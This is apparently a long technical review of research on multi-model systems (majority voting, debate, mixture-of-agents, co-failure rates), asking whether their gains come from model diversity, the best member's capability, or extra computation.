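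The diversity coefficients are also positive. At equal quality, more varied answers went with better results, so the regression doesn't support the claim that only the best model matters. The coefficients depend on which models are in the pool. The three models' accuracies on CRUX range from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation of quality is a large difference there. If the three models were nearly equal in accuracy, quality would hardly vary and diversity could easily matter more. The Vendi Score also counts any difference between answers, including different wordings of the same mistake.

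### Votes among current models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026) used newer ones in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a single-author preprint separate from the ModelSwitch paper. The preprint is mainly about how often all the members of a system fail at once, but it also includes a voting test of 15 models, from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to GPT-5-nano. For each of the 455 possible groups of three, Chen calculated the majority vote's accuracy and subtracted the accuracy of the group's best member.

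On average, voting was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member alone on MMLU-Pro, the harder test, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of four easier tests. The models agree more on the easier questions, so the weaker ones have fewer chances to outvote a strong one.

An average over every possible group is a poor guide to how a well-chosen group performs, because it includes groups nobody has to use, such as Opus with two of the weakest models. A larger audit, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), is also a single-author preprint and is separate from the adjudicator experiments described earlier. It had 30 models answer 500 MMLU-Pro questions and analyzed the 356 on which a program could read every model's answer. Of the 4,060 possible groups of three, 10% beat their best member by majority vote.

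In each of these groups, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best one missed. A perfect selector would therefore always have beaten the best member, but voting rarely did, and the routers Chen trained to choose a model for each question gained almost nothing. Kim also reports a much lower share of winners, 1.3%, for all groups of two to four models. This figure is little evidence about diversity, because the voting rule requires more than half the members to be right, so a pair can't win and two-to-two ties count as errors.

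### Choosing the best model on the test questions

Both studies pick the best member using the same questions on which they test the vote. This favours that member in the comparison, because part of its score may be luck.

Suppose three models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 200 questions. By chance, each score will typically be off by about 3 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the three will be about 82.4% on average. A vote with a true accuracy of 82% would then appear slightly worse than the highest-scoring model, although it is actually 2 points better than any of the three. The bias is largest when the models are about equally good, which is also when voting has the best chance of helping.

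Kim measured the effect by randomly splitting the 356 questions in half 20 times, choosing each group's best member on one half and comparing it with the group's vote on the other. The share of groups of three that beat their best member rose from 10% to an average of 19%. Some of this rise probably comes from the noisier scores that half as many questions produce. Since most groups lose, extra noise turns more losses into wins than the reverse. But even when the best member was chosen fairly, about four in five groups failed to beat it.

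Chen did not use a separate set of questions to choose the best model, which may have biased the comparison. A bias of a few points can't explain the average loss of 10 points on MMLU-Pro, but it could account for part of the 2-point loss on the easier questions.

### Do diversity measures restate capability?

Developers sometimes choose which models to combine by how diverse they are. Kim asked whether the usual measures of diversity provide any information that the models' accuracies don't. Most of these measures compare which questions each of two models got right. Suppose that on 100 questions both models are right on 70, exactly one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. Their disagreement is 20%. Their double-fault rate, the share of questions that both get wrong, is 10%. Their strict diversity, Kim's term for the share that at least one gets wrong, is 30%.

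The average error rate of two models always equals their double-fault rate plus half their disagreement, here 10% + 10% = 20%. Models that make more errors therefore tend to look more diverse. Ranking groups of three models by strict diversity gave almost the same order as ranking them by average error rate, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean identical order.

Kim then tested how well five measures predict the gain over the best member. To control for capability, Kim ranked the groups on every quantity, removed the part of each ranking predicted by the ranks of the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy, and correlated the remainders. The table gives the results for groups of three on MMLU-Pro.

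| Measure | Correlation with the gain | After controlling for capability | Variation that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.65 | +0.34 | 99% |
| Disagreement | −0.67 | +0.29 | 92% |
| Double-fault rate | −0.45 | −0.43 | 86% |
| Error overlap (double-fault rate ÷ strict diversity) | +0.54 | −0.23 | 56% |
| Focal diversity (how rarely the others fail when one member does) | −0.54 | +0.05 | 45% |

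Without controlling for capability, diversity appears harmful, because groups that disagree a lot mostly have weak members, which lose votes. Among groups of similar capability, more disagreement goes with a higher gain. This reversal is fragile, though, because the figure for strict diversity fell from +0.34 to +0.09 when Kim used a control that also allows for curved relationships.

Only the double-fault rate had a stable relationship with the gain. The relationship stayed negative under every control, at −0.47 with the curved control and −0.51 when Kim compared only groups with the same best accuracy and nearly the same average. It was also negative on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effect that remains after these controls supports the disagreement view. If two models' average accuracy stays the same, each one-point drop in their double-fault rate raises their disagreement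 by two points, so the groups that do better at a given accuracy are those whose members fail on different questions.

The effect is too small to be useful for choosing a group's members. It weakened to about −0.2 on the hardest questions and almost vanished among nine models from Chinese developers. When Kim used the double-fault rate on half the questions to predict which groups would win on the other half, the AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The audit is also purely observational, since it compares groups that happen to differ and does not test what happens when the members' errors are changed.

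### Members of similar accuracy

Defenders of mixing models can reply that weak members caused the harm in these results, and that a fair test of diversity needs members of similar accuracy. Chen ran such a test on MMLU-Pro with six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%. The test compared combining three answers per question from different models with combining three separate answers from the best model alone.

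The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. A standard formula shows why this could matter. If *k* numerical estimates have the same error variance *σ*² and their errors correlate at *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

With three estimates, the variance of the average is 0.87*σ*² at a correlation of 0.80 and 0.61*σ*² at 0.42. More repeated answers can't bring the first figure down to the second, because at a correlation of 0.80 the variance never falls below 0.80*σ*². The formula applies to averages and doesn't apply directly to multiple-choice answers, but the tendency should be similar.

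The mixed side won by an average of 2.7 points. Chen repeated the comparison 60 times, each time changing which of the models' answers were used to measure the correlations and which were used to test the combinations. The mixed side won every time, by between 1 and 5 points. All 60 comparisons drew on the same answers to the same questions, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not that it would hold for other questions or models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the models' errors correlated at 0.59, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

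The preprint presents the advantage without qualification in its abstract, but describes it in the detailed discussion as supported in one setting and not established. The test covered only one band of models, and Chen reports that another way of combining the answers gave a smaller lead that was not significant. On the other hand, the mixed group still did better even though its members were not really equal, with some as much as 12 points weaker than the best one.

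Li and colleagues tested a more closely matched pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which score 66.4% and 66.2% on MMLU. Combining three answers from each, with Qwen2-7B as adjudicator, gave 70.7%, which is between the 71.3% from six Llama answers and the 69.0% from six Qwen2-7B answers. A developer who knew only the single-run scores could hardly have predicted which model was better to repeat, and mixing them came within 0.6 points of the better choice.

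In another test, Qwen2-7B first combined 30 of its own answers, and then a second model was added. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which scores about 5 points lower than Qwen2-7B on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. The two tests fit the view that a different model helps if it is about as accurate as the first, but each test involves only a few small models and one benchmark.

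### Mixed members and copies

Another way to test mixing is to run the same protocol twice, once with different models and once with copies of a single model. Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026) did this with a form of debate in their preprint *Mixture-of-Models*. In each round, three models answer the question and score one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the system's answer, and the models see the scores and criticism before they try again.

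On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, a team of three small models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B) scored 82.5%, while three copies of Qwen3-8B scored 72.4%. With larger models, the mixed team scored 91.1% and three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.9%. Pecerskis and Smirnovs conclude that the improvement came from the differences between the models, not just from the extra computation.

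Pecerskis and Smirnovs write that they copied the best-performing model of each team, but by their own measurements they copied a weaker one. In the smaller team, they copied Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.2% alone, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 74.2%, both by majority over three answers. In the larger team, they copied Qwen3-Next-80B, which scored 78.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.1%. Each mixed team therefore included a stronger model than the one copied, so capability could explain its lead. Three copies of GPT-OSS-20B would have been the right comparison for the smaller team.

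Pecerskis and Smirnovs also scored each system by its best round, which they picked using the test problems. This creates the same bias as choosing the best model that way. It favours the larger mixed team more, because that team ran for eight rounds and the copies ran for only five. The larger team led by only two answers in 90.

The smaller mixed team's result is nevertheless hard to explain by its best member alone. The team still reached 80.0% when it stopped by a rule based on the models' scores for one another, instead of at its best round. That is about 6 points more than GPT-OSS-20B with three answers, even though one team member, Gemma-3-12B, solved only 23.3% of the problems alone. In this protocol, the models can give a bad answer a low score, so a weak member does less damage than in an equal vote.

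Gemma was weak at some things, but it had the highest score of the three, 52.9%, on a set of hard programming problems. The comparison is doubtful because Qwen3-8B returned no answer to more than half of the problems when it worked alone.

Combining copies of the same model also improved results a great deal, without a different or stronger model. Qwen3-8B solved 46.7% of the AIME problems with a single answer and 72.4% when three copies scored and revised one another's work. Qwen3-Next-80B went from 70.0% to 88.9%.

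## The case for extra computation

On the computation view, a multi-model system does well because it makes more attempts at a question or reasons about it for longer. If one model would improve about as much with the same resources, the improvement does not come from the other models or their discussion. A developer who accepts this view would keep one model and either sample it more often or let it reason for longer.

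### Voting before the debate starts

A debate adds several answers, and a discussion of them, to a single run. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the two additions separately. Five copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions from seven benchmarks, including ones on arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The study compared a majority vote over the copies' opening answers with a majority vote after they had debated.

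The plain vote did best on average and a single run did worst. By the averages that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recomputed, using five answers instead of one added about 7.6 points, and two rounds of debate then took away about 3.1. The debate still beat a single run, so a researcher who tested only those two would have wrongly credited the discussion with a gain that came from using more answers. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, slightly below that of a single run.

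Almost all of the vote's lead over debate comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% alone, 99% with voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, voting and debate were nearly equal on average, and debate scored higher in six of the ten pairings of model and benchmark. The experiment is good evidence that discussion did not produce the gain, but weaker evidence that discussion is generally harmful. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 75.7% alone on the GSM8K mathematics problems, 94.3% with voting and 94.0% after debate.

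### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, giving each a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five opening answers are right. Reading all five, including its own, brings an agent's expected weights to 9 and 6, which still gives 60%. In a particular debate, the agent might read four right answers and rise to 67%, or two and fall to 53%, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues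 prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does at the start for identical agents who all read one another.

In this example, a majority vote over the opening answers is right 68.3% of the time. One round of discussion leaves each agent's average accuracy at 60%, but makes the agents more alike because they have all read the same five answers. A vote after the discussion is therefore right only 67.5% of the time. The same thing may have happened to Qwen on arithmetic. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds. If the agents also came to share their mistakes, a final vote could no longer correct them.

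The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer is exactly as persuasive as a right one. A real model can read the reasoning behind an answer and may spot a mistake in it. To measure how much favoring right answers could help, Choi and colleagues made every agent that had once given the right answer keep it. This raised Qwen's score in a five-round debate from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Two rules that used the majority's answer instead scored 75.2% and 75.8%, above the ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

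### How one good answer can win

Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different assumptions and prove that debate can beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate this argument and compare it with the martingale theorem. In Hu and colleagues' model, each question has an underlying concept, such as the correct way to understand a puzzle, and agents treat one another's answers as evidence about it. An answer is stronger evidence if it is much more likely under one concept than under another.

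For instance, suppose two concepts seem equally plausible at first. Four agents give a wrong answer that is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. A fifth gives an answer that is 10 times as likely under the right concept. The combined odds are 10 to 1.5⁴, or about 2 to 1, in favour of the right concept. An agent that reads all five answers will therefore probably agree with the fifth, whereas a majority vote would choose the wrong answer by four to one.

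The proof requires at least one opening answer to fit the true concept better than it fits any other concept. Hu and colleagues call such an answer a correct seed. The proof also assumes that an agent's answer depends only on the concept, so each answer is separate evidence. Under these and some further technical conditions, the debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote over the opening answers.

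Yoa and colleagues conclude that the two theorems are compatible. Discussion changes nothing on average when right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, and it helps when right answers are more persuasive. This reasoning is sound, but neither theorem can show how persuasive right answers are to real models, and Hu and colleagues assume much of what defenders of debate would need to demonstrate. Yoa and colleagues' own system starts with one model and consults another only when the first is unsure, which uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single run.

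### The accuracy above which discussion hurts

Researchers can measure this persuasiveness by counting how often agents change their answers for the better and for the worse. Let *r* be the probability that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and *c* the probability that it corrupts a right one. If a share *p* of the agents is right before the round, the discussion adds (1 − *p*)*r* to this share and removes *pc*, so

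change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pc*.

Setting the change to zero gives *r* − *pr* − *pc* = 0, and therefore a threshold of

*p** = *r*/(*r* + *c*).

Discussion raises the agents' average accuracy below this threshold and lowers it above. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this the conformity-to-truth threshold.

If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and corrupts 10% of right ones, it raises the share of right agents only when that share is below a threshold of 0.3/0.4 = 75%. If 60 of 100 agents are right, discussion corrects 12 and corrupts 6, leaving 66 right. But if 90 are right, it corrects 3 and corrupts 9, leaving 84. Each further round multiplies the distance from 75% by 0.6, so strong and weak groups both end up near 75%.

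Discussion that corrects wrong agents at three times the rate it corrupts right ones still lowers accuracy when the agents are more than 75% accurate, because they have more than three right answers to lose for every wrong one to correct. At 90% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than nine times the corruption rate for discussion to help. A mechanical check can reduce corruption. If a program runs the tests for a piece of code and rejects every change that breaks it, the corruption rate falls towards zero and the accuracy below which discussion helps rises towards 100%.

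The formula unrealistically assumes that *r* and *c* don't depend on how many of the other agents are right. An agent is probably easier to correct when most of its peers disagree with it. The formula also gives the accuracy of the average agent rather than that of the final vote. In the example with 60 right agents out of 100, one round of discussion raises the average to 66%, but a vote among five independent agents, each 60% accurate, would reach 68.3% on a two-option question without any discussion.

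### Accounting for resources

A fair comparison between a system and a baseline depends on what counts as the same resources. PACE, the evaluation method that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes, records six resources separately: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. A system and its baseline will never match on all six, so the researcher must state which ones the comparison controls before looking at the results.

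The baseline's resources don't have to match the system's exactly, as long as the researcher knows which used more. A researcher can show that a system gains from communication if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the controlled resources. A gain is ruled out if the baseline used no more than the system and did at least as well. The vote in Choi and colleagues' experiment is a clear example of a baseline that rules out a gain. It necessarily used less computation than the debate, which had to produce the same five opening answers before discussion could begin.

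Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 system configurations from nine published studies, including Choi and colleagues'. Of the 123 gains over a single run, 53 disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling instead. By the audit's estimate, only 15 of those 53 had been clearly larger than chance variation in the first place. The other 70 gains survived, but that does not prove that communication helped, because repeated sampling may have used fewer tokens than the systems it was compared with.

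On average, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points lower than sampled baselines. The difference was only 1.2 points in the two studies that held a named resource equal. These averages describe the nine papers, not the field. Six of the papers set out to question the benefits of multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search.

An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions accompanies the audit. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. Repeated sampling reached 58.1% with 16 answers. The difference of about 1.5 points could easily be chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from −6.5 to +3.5. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

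In another condition, the researcher replaced every message in the debate with one about a different question. This version scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate, so the content of the messages can't have mattered much. The real debate also ended with unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A system that escalates disagreements would not have flagged any of these errors.

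### Equal limits on thinking

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit how many tokens this reasoning uses. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with several multi-agent systems under the same total limit. The single agent could use all of it, while the systems had to divide it among their agents. The questions, from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue, require a model to combine several facts, for example by finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The experiment used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and two versions of Gemini 2.5, with the same model in every role within each run.

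The table shows the average accuracy over all models and both benchmarks. In the chain, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. In the last column, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate | Judge picks one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
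| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the multi-agent systems can reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the highest average, but it hardly improves beyond 1,000, while the debate and the judged answers continue to improve and almost catch up. Dividing a small budget therefore hurts performance, but the choice between these designs matters little when the budget is large. Both findings support the computation view, since no multi-agent system beat the single agent's average once the budget allowed useful reasoning.

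Although both systems had a 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, a single run of Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average, while the chain produced about 500. The single agent's lead is more impressive because it used fewer tokens.

The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was an exception. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, a debate among copies of the model beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela also tested a single agent prompted to list several interpretations of the question and choose one before answering. The prompt closed more than half of the gap on average.

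A single agent also did clearly worse than the chain when 70% of the tokens in the source text were replaced with random ones, though it did better than the chain when 30% were replaced. Tran and Kiela suggest that working in separate steps helps a model filter out misleading material.

### Equal numbers of calls

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over many steps. Their multi-agent team has a planner that sets goals, an executor that chooses each action, and a critic that comments when progress stalls. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays all three roles. They ran one automatic search to improve the team's prompts and another to improve a single executor's, with the same limit on model calls for each.

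On 134 simulated household tasks, the single agent succeeded in 75.4% and the team in 76.9%, a difference of two tasks. The number of calls was equal only during the search for prompts. In the test, the team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the team was not clearly better even with 1.8 times as many calls.

The experiment is too small to show that the team is no better than the single agent. Their results differed on only 16 tasks, of which the team won nine and the single agent seven, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The equal search budget also put the team at a disadvantage, because it uses up its calls faster and so can try fewer prompts. The search ended with no special instructions for the planner or the critic. However, when Dylan and colleagues gave the team as many practice runs as the single agent, which took two to three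 times the calls, both scored 73.9%.

### Discussion ahead at a similar cost

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, published in May 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. Its best debate setup scored 1.3 points higher than the best repeated sampling, and its best mixture-of-agents setup scored 2.7 points higher. The paper estimates the computing time each method uses, including the time a chip needs to load the model from memory. Every role used Llama 3.1 70B, so the lead can't come from a stronger member or from differences between models.

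Repeated sampling stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest version tested, which had five agents and four layers. If this pattern is real, more samples would not have closed the gap between the two methods. A model that reads several attempts can combine correct steps from different ones, which a vote over final answers cannot do.

The lead is small, though. Each score is based on 1,000 questions and has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The paper also compares each method's best configuration on the test questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary and repeated sampling has only one, so they probably had more chances of a lucky result. However, the paper reports similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. It is unclear why mixture-of-agents did so much better here than in Sajjadi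 Mohammadabadi's experiment, which used the same benchmark. That experiment used a smaller model and only two layers, and it measured computation in tokens.

Two other results in the paper show that some forms of extra computation are less useful than others. Having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own answer used more computation than one ordinary run but produced worse results. Additional attempts also didn't make up for using a less capable model. No method brought the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to even 53%, while one run of the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% and cost less than the most expensive of those methods.

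Extra computation also raised accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. With 15 to 20 times the computation of one run, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. A system that uses more computation on hard questions, however it identifies them, could therefore keep most of the gain with much less computation on average.

### When the members know different things

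All these experiments with equal resources gave every role to the same model, so they test whether discussion or a division of labour is worth the computation it uses, but not whether using different models is. PACE doesn't settle that question either, because one of its baselines is a vote among different models. A system of communicating agents could fail to beat that baseline even if mixing the models had produced a large gain.

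Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran one exploratory test of mixing different models. Combining Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between the members' errors by 0.175 but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points on 250 questions.

A theorem in the same paper seems to rule out any benefit from discussion when all agents receive the same prompt. Let *S* be the shared prompt, *Xᵢ* any further evidence that only agent *i* has, *Y* the right answer and *H* the transcript of the discussion. The theorem uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It states that

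if *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then *I*(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0.

Agents compose their messages from the prompt, their private evidence and chance. Chance adds no information about the answer, so if the private evidence adds none beyond what the prompt contains, the messages add none either. Tran and Kiela use the same principle to argue that an agent with the full text can always do at least as well as one that reads other agents' summaries of it.

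Both arguments concern an ideal reader, who draws every possible conclusion from a text at once. Such a reader learns nothing from the solution to a sum, because the sum already determines it. A real model may well learn from a solution it had not worked out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this and notes that the theorem therefore does not establish whether debate or repeated sampling is better.

The theorem applies even less well to different models, because their training gave them different knowledge. Suppose a prompt asks for the melting point of a rare compound, which model A learned in training and model B did not. Both receive the same prompt, but A's answer gives B new information. What A learned in training is therefore private evidence, so the theorem's condition no longer holds and the theorem gives no reason to expect discussion to be useless. Copies of one model have the same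 facts in their weights, so the theorem comes closer to describing what happens between them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication might help: models with different errors, outside checks, and evidence divided among the agents.

Some of the earlier results are hard to explain by computation alone. In the ModelSwitch experiments, 48 answers from two small models did slightly better than 512 from the better of the two alone. In the Self-MoA experiments, however, several answers from the best model beat a mixture of models that used the same number of calls.

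### Different approaches from one model

Developers can get different errors by varying the instructions they give one model, as well as by adding a second model. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three readings of each yes-or-no question. They compared a vote over one model's answers to the three readings with a vote of three models on a single reading. For OpenAI's GPT models, the vote over readings averaged 1.4 points below the best reading, and the vote of models averaged 3.7 points below the best model.

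This is weak evidence for varying the question. The vote of models combined GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4, so it could be expected to fall further short of its best member. More importantly, GPT-4 answering the original question beat the vote over readings on two of the three benchmarks, scoring 80.4% against 77.9% on BoolQ and 74.9% against 69.7% on StrategyQA. The vote was better only on the medical questions of PubMedQA, at 81.8% against 68.5%.

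Rosales and Miret report a far larger benefit for Meta's Llama models, where the vote over readings beat the best reading by 11.1 points on average. Voting can't explain all of this gain. Llama 2 scored 9.4%, 8.0% and 9.7% on the three readings of the BoolQ questions, yet the vote scored 39.4%. Even if no two readings had been right on the same question, at least one would have been right on only about 27% of the questions. The evaluation probably treated unreadable answers differently when it counted votes.

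Choi and colleagues prompted copies of Qwen2.5-7B to take different roles, such as doctor, mathematician or programmer. They compared a vote among these copies with a vote among the same number of identically prompted copies. On the GSM8K math problems, the vote with different roles scored 93.7% and the vote without them scored 94.0%. On medical questions, the scores were 82.4% and 79.4%. Role prompts alone made little difference in mathematics and may have helped somewhat in medicine.

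Asking models to solve a problem in different ways seems more promising than assigning them roles. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of proofs for mathematics competition problems. The smaller models often accepted flawed proofs because they repeated the faulty reasoning or filled a gap without mentioning it. The researchers made use of this gap-filling in one prompt, which tells the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial.

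No single prompt was enough to find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt led the open model GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error in 108 of them, and at least one of 12 prompts did so in 137. The figure of 137 is an upper limit, like oracle accuracy, because a system would still have to recognise which objections are justified, and the prompts also led the model to reject many correct proofs. An automatic search had also developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs.

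To build a usable judge, Naik and colleagues combined five runs of a general prompt with seven specialised ones and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 runs approved it. On the ProofBench data set, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The model also became more consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row on 92.0% of the proofs instead of 76.8%.

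The 85.2% result used 12 calls and the 75.5% result used one, so the improvement reflects both varied prompts and more attempts. It still shows that a system can benefit from disagreement without a second model. Varied prompts make a model examine a proof in ways it otherwise would not, but they cannot supply facts it never learned.

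## Whether models fail on the same questions

A system that escalates only disagreements can't catch a wrong answer that all its models give. How often models share errors also matters to the other two explanations. If the weaker models fail wherever the strongest one fails, a developer loses nothing by using the strongest alone. If copies of one model share more errors than different models do, as they did in Chen's matched-quality test, more attempts by one model can't fully replace a second model.

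Models can also fail on the same question by giving different wrong answers, and their disagreement is then still a warning sign. The co-failure rate counts these cases as well as matching wrong answers, while some studies count only the matching ones, so the two kinds of figures are not interchangeable.

### The most a selector can gain

A system that can only return a member's answer cannot exceed the oracle accuracy. This ceiling is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the co-failure rate. Chen subtracts the accuracy *a* of the best single model to find how much room is left for improvement:

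largest possible gain = (1 − *β*) − *a* = (1 − *a*) − *β*.

Since 1 − *a* is the best model's error rate, a selector can gain at most that error rate minus the co-failure rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, model A is wrong on 130 and both models are wrong on 60. A perfect selector would gain the 70 questions that only B gets right, an improvement of 7 percentage points over A.

Chen calls these results elementary, and the ceiling was known from research on older classifiers. The results are useful because a developer can estimate the ceiling from a few hundred graded questions before building anything. If the best model fails on 10% of the questions and all the models fail together on 8%, even a perfect router would gain only 2 points, which may not justify its cost. A low co-failure rate leaves more room for improvement, but a real system still has to pick the right answer.

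When all members give the same answer, a selector can only return what the best member would have returned. Any gain over the best member must therefore come from contested questions, where the members' answers differ. Finding the whole gain there doesn't show what caused it. For example, an adjudicator that can solve the problems itself might pick the member's answer that matches its own. Its gain would come entirely from contested questions, even though its own capability produced it.

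The ceiling doesn't apply to an adjudicator that can write a new answer. In the same example, a perfect selector reaches only 94%, while a perfect adjudicator can reach 96% by solving the contested questions itself. If the adjudicator examined all 1,000 questions, it could correct the shared mistakes too. Agents in a debate can also switch to an answer that none of them gave at first, so the co-failure rate of their opening answers doesn't limit the final result.

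### Three models with uncorrelated errors

Developers often use the correlation between pairs of models' errors to judge whether the models will complement each other. If two models' accuracies are known, this correlation determines how often both fail on the same question. Chen shows with a small example that pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail on the same question.

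Models A, B and C are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, so any two are both wrong on a quarter of them. The table gives two ways this can happen, each with four equally common kinds of question.

| | Who is wrong on each kind of question | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number wrong is always even | nobody; A and B; A and C; B and C | never | 25% |
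| Number wrong is always odd | only A; only B; only C; all three | 25% | 75% |

In both rows, each model is wrong on two of the four kinds of question, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. The accuracies and pairwise correlations are therefore the same in both cases, yet a perfect selector would score 100% in one and 75% in the other. If all three models' errors were fully independent, the co-failure rate would be one eighth.

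The last column, which assumes questions with two options, shows the opposite trend. When the three models never all fail on the same question, the majority vote is right only 25% of the time. A low co-failure rate therefore helps a system that can recognise a correct minority answer, but it does not guarantee an accurate majority vote.

Chen suggests a reason why real models might fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. Suppose a share *π* of the questions defeats every model, and on the others each model errs independently with probability *α*. With *m* models, the co-failure rate is

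*β* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*α*^*m*.

If every model fails on the same 5% of questions and each fails independently on 20% of the rest, the co-failure rate is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for ten. Adding more models can never bring it below 5%. A common statistical model fitted to the same accuracies and pairwise correlations would predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero.

### How often every model is wrong

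Chen measured co-failure in June 2026 using a pool of up to 67 models, from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pool excluded variants designed to reason at length before answering.

| Questions | Models | Every model wrong | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
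| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On MATH-500, the best model scored 83.6%. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, so a perfect selector could have scored 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points. The statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.1% of the questions. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with an uncertainty interval from 1.7 to 3.4 times. A more detailed version, which used each pair's own correlation, predicted 2.3%. The discrepancy grew with the number of models, from none for pairs to 2.5 times for all 67, as one would expect if all the models fail on some questions for a common reason.

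If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, or the grading program fails to recognise a correct answer, every model will appear to fail for a reason unrelated to the models themselves. Because every model failed on only 17 problems, a few such errors would change the result considerably. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader. Models failed together there too, but the evidence is only five problems. The two mathematics sets differ mainly in difficulty, so agreement between them adds less evidence than agreement between two separate subjects would.

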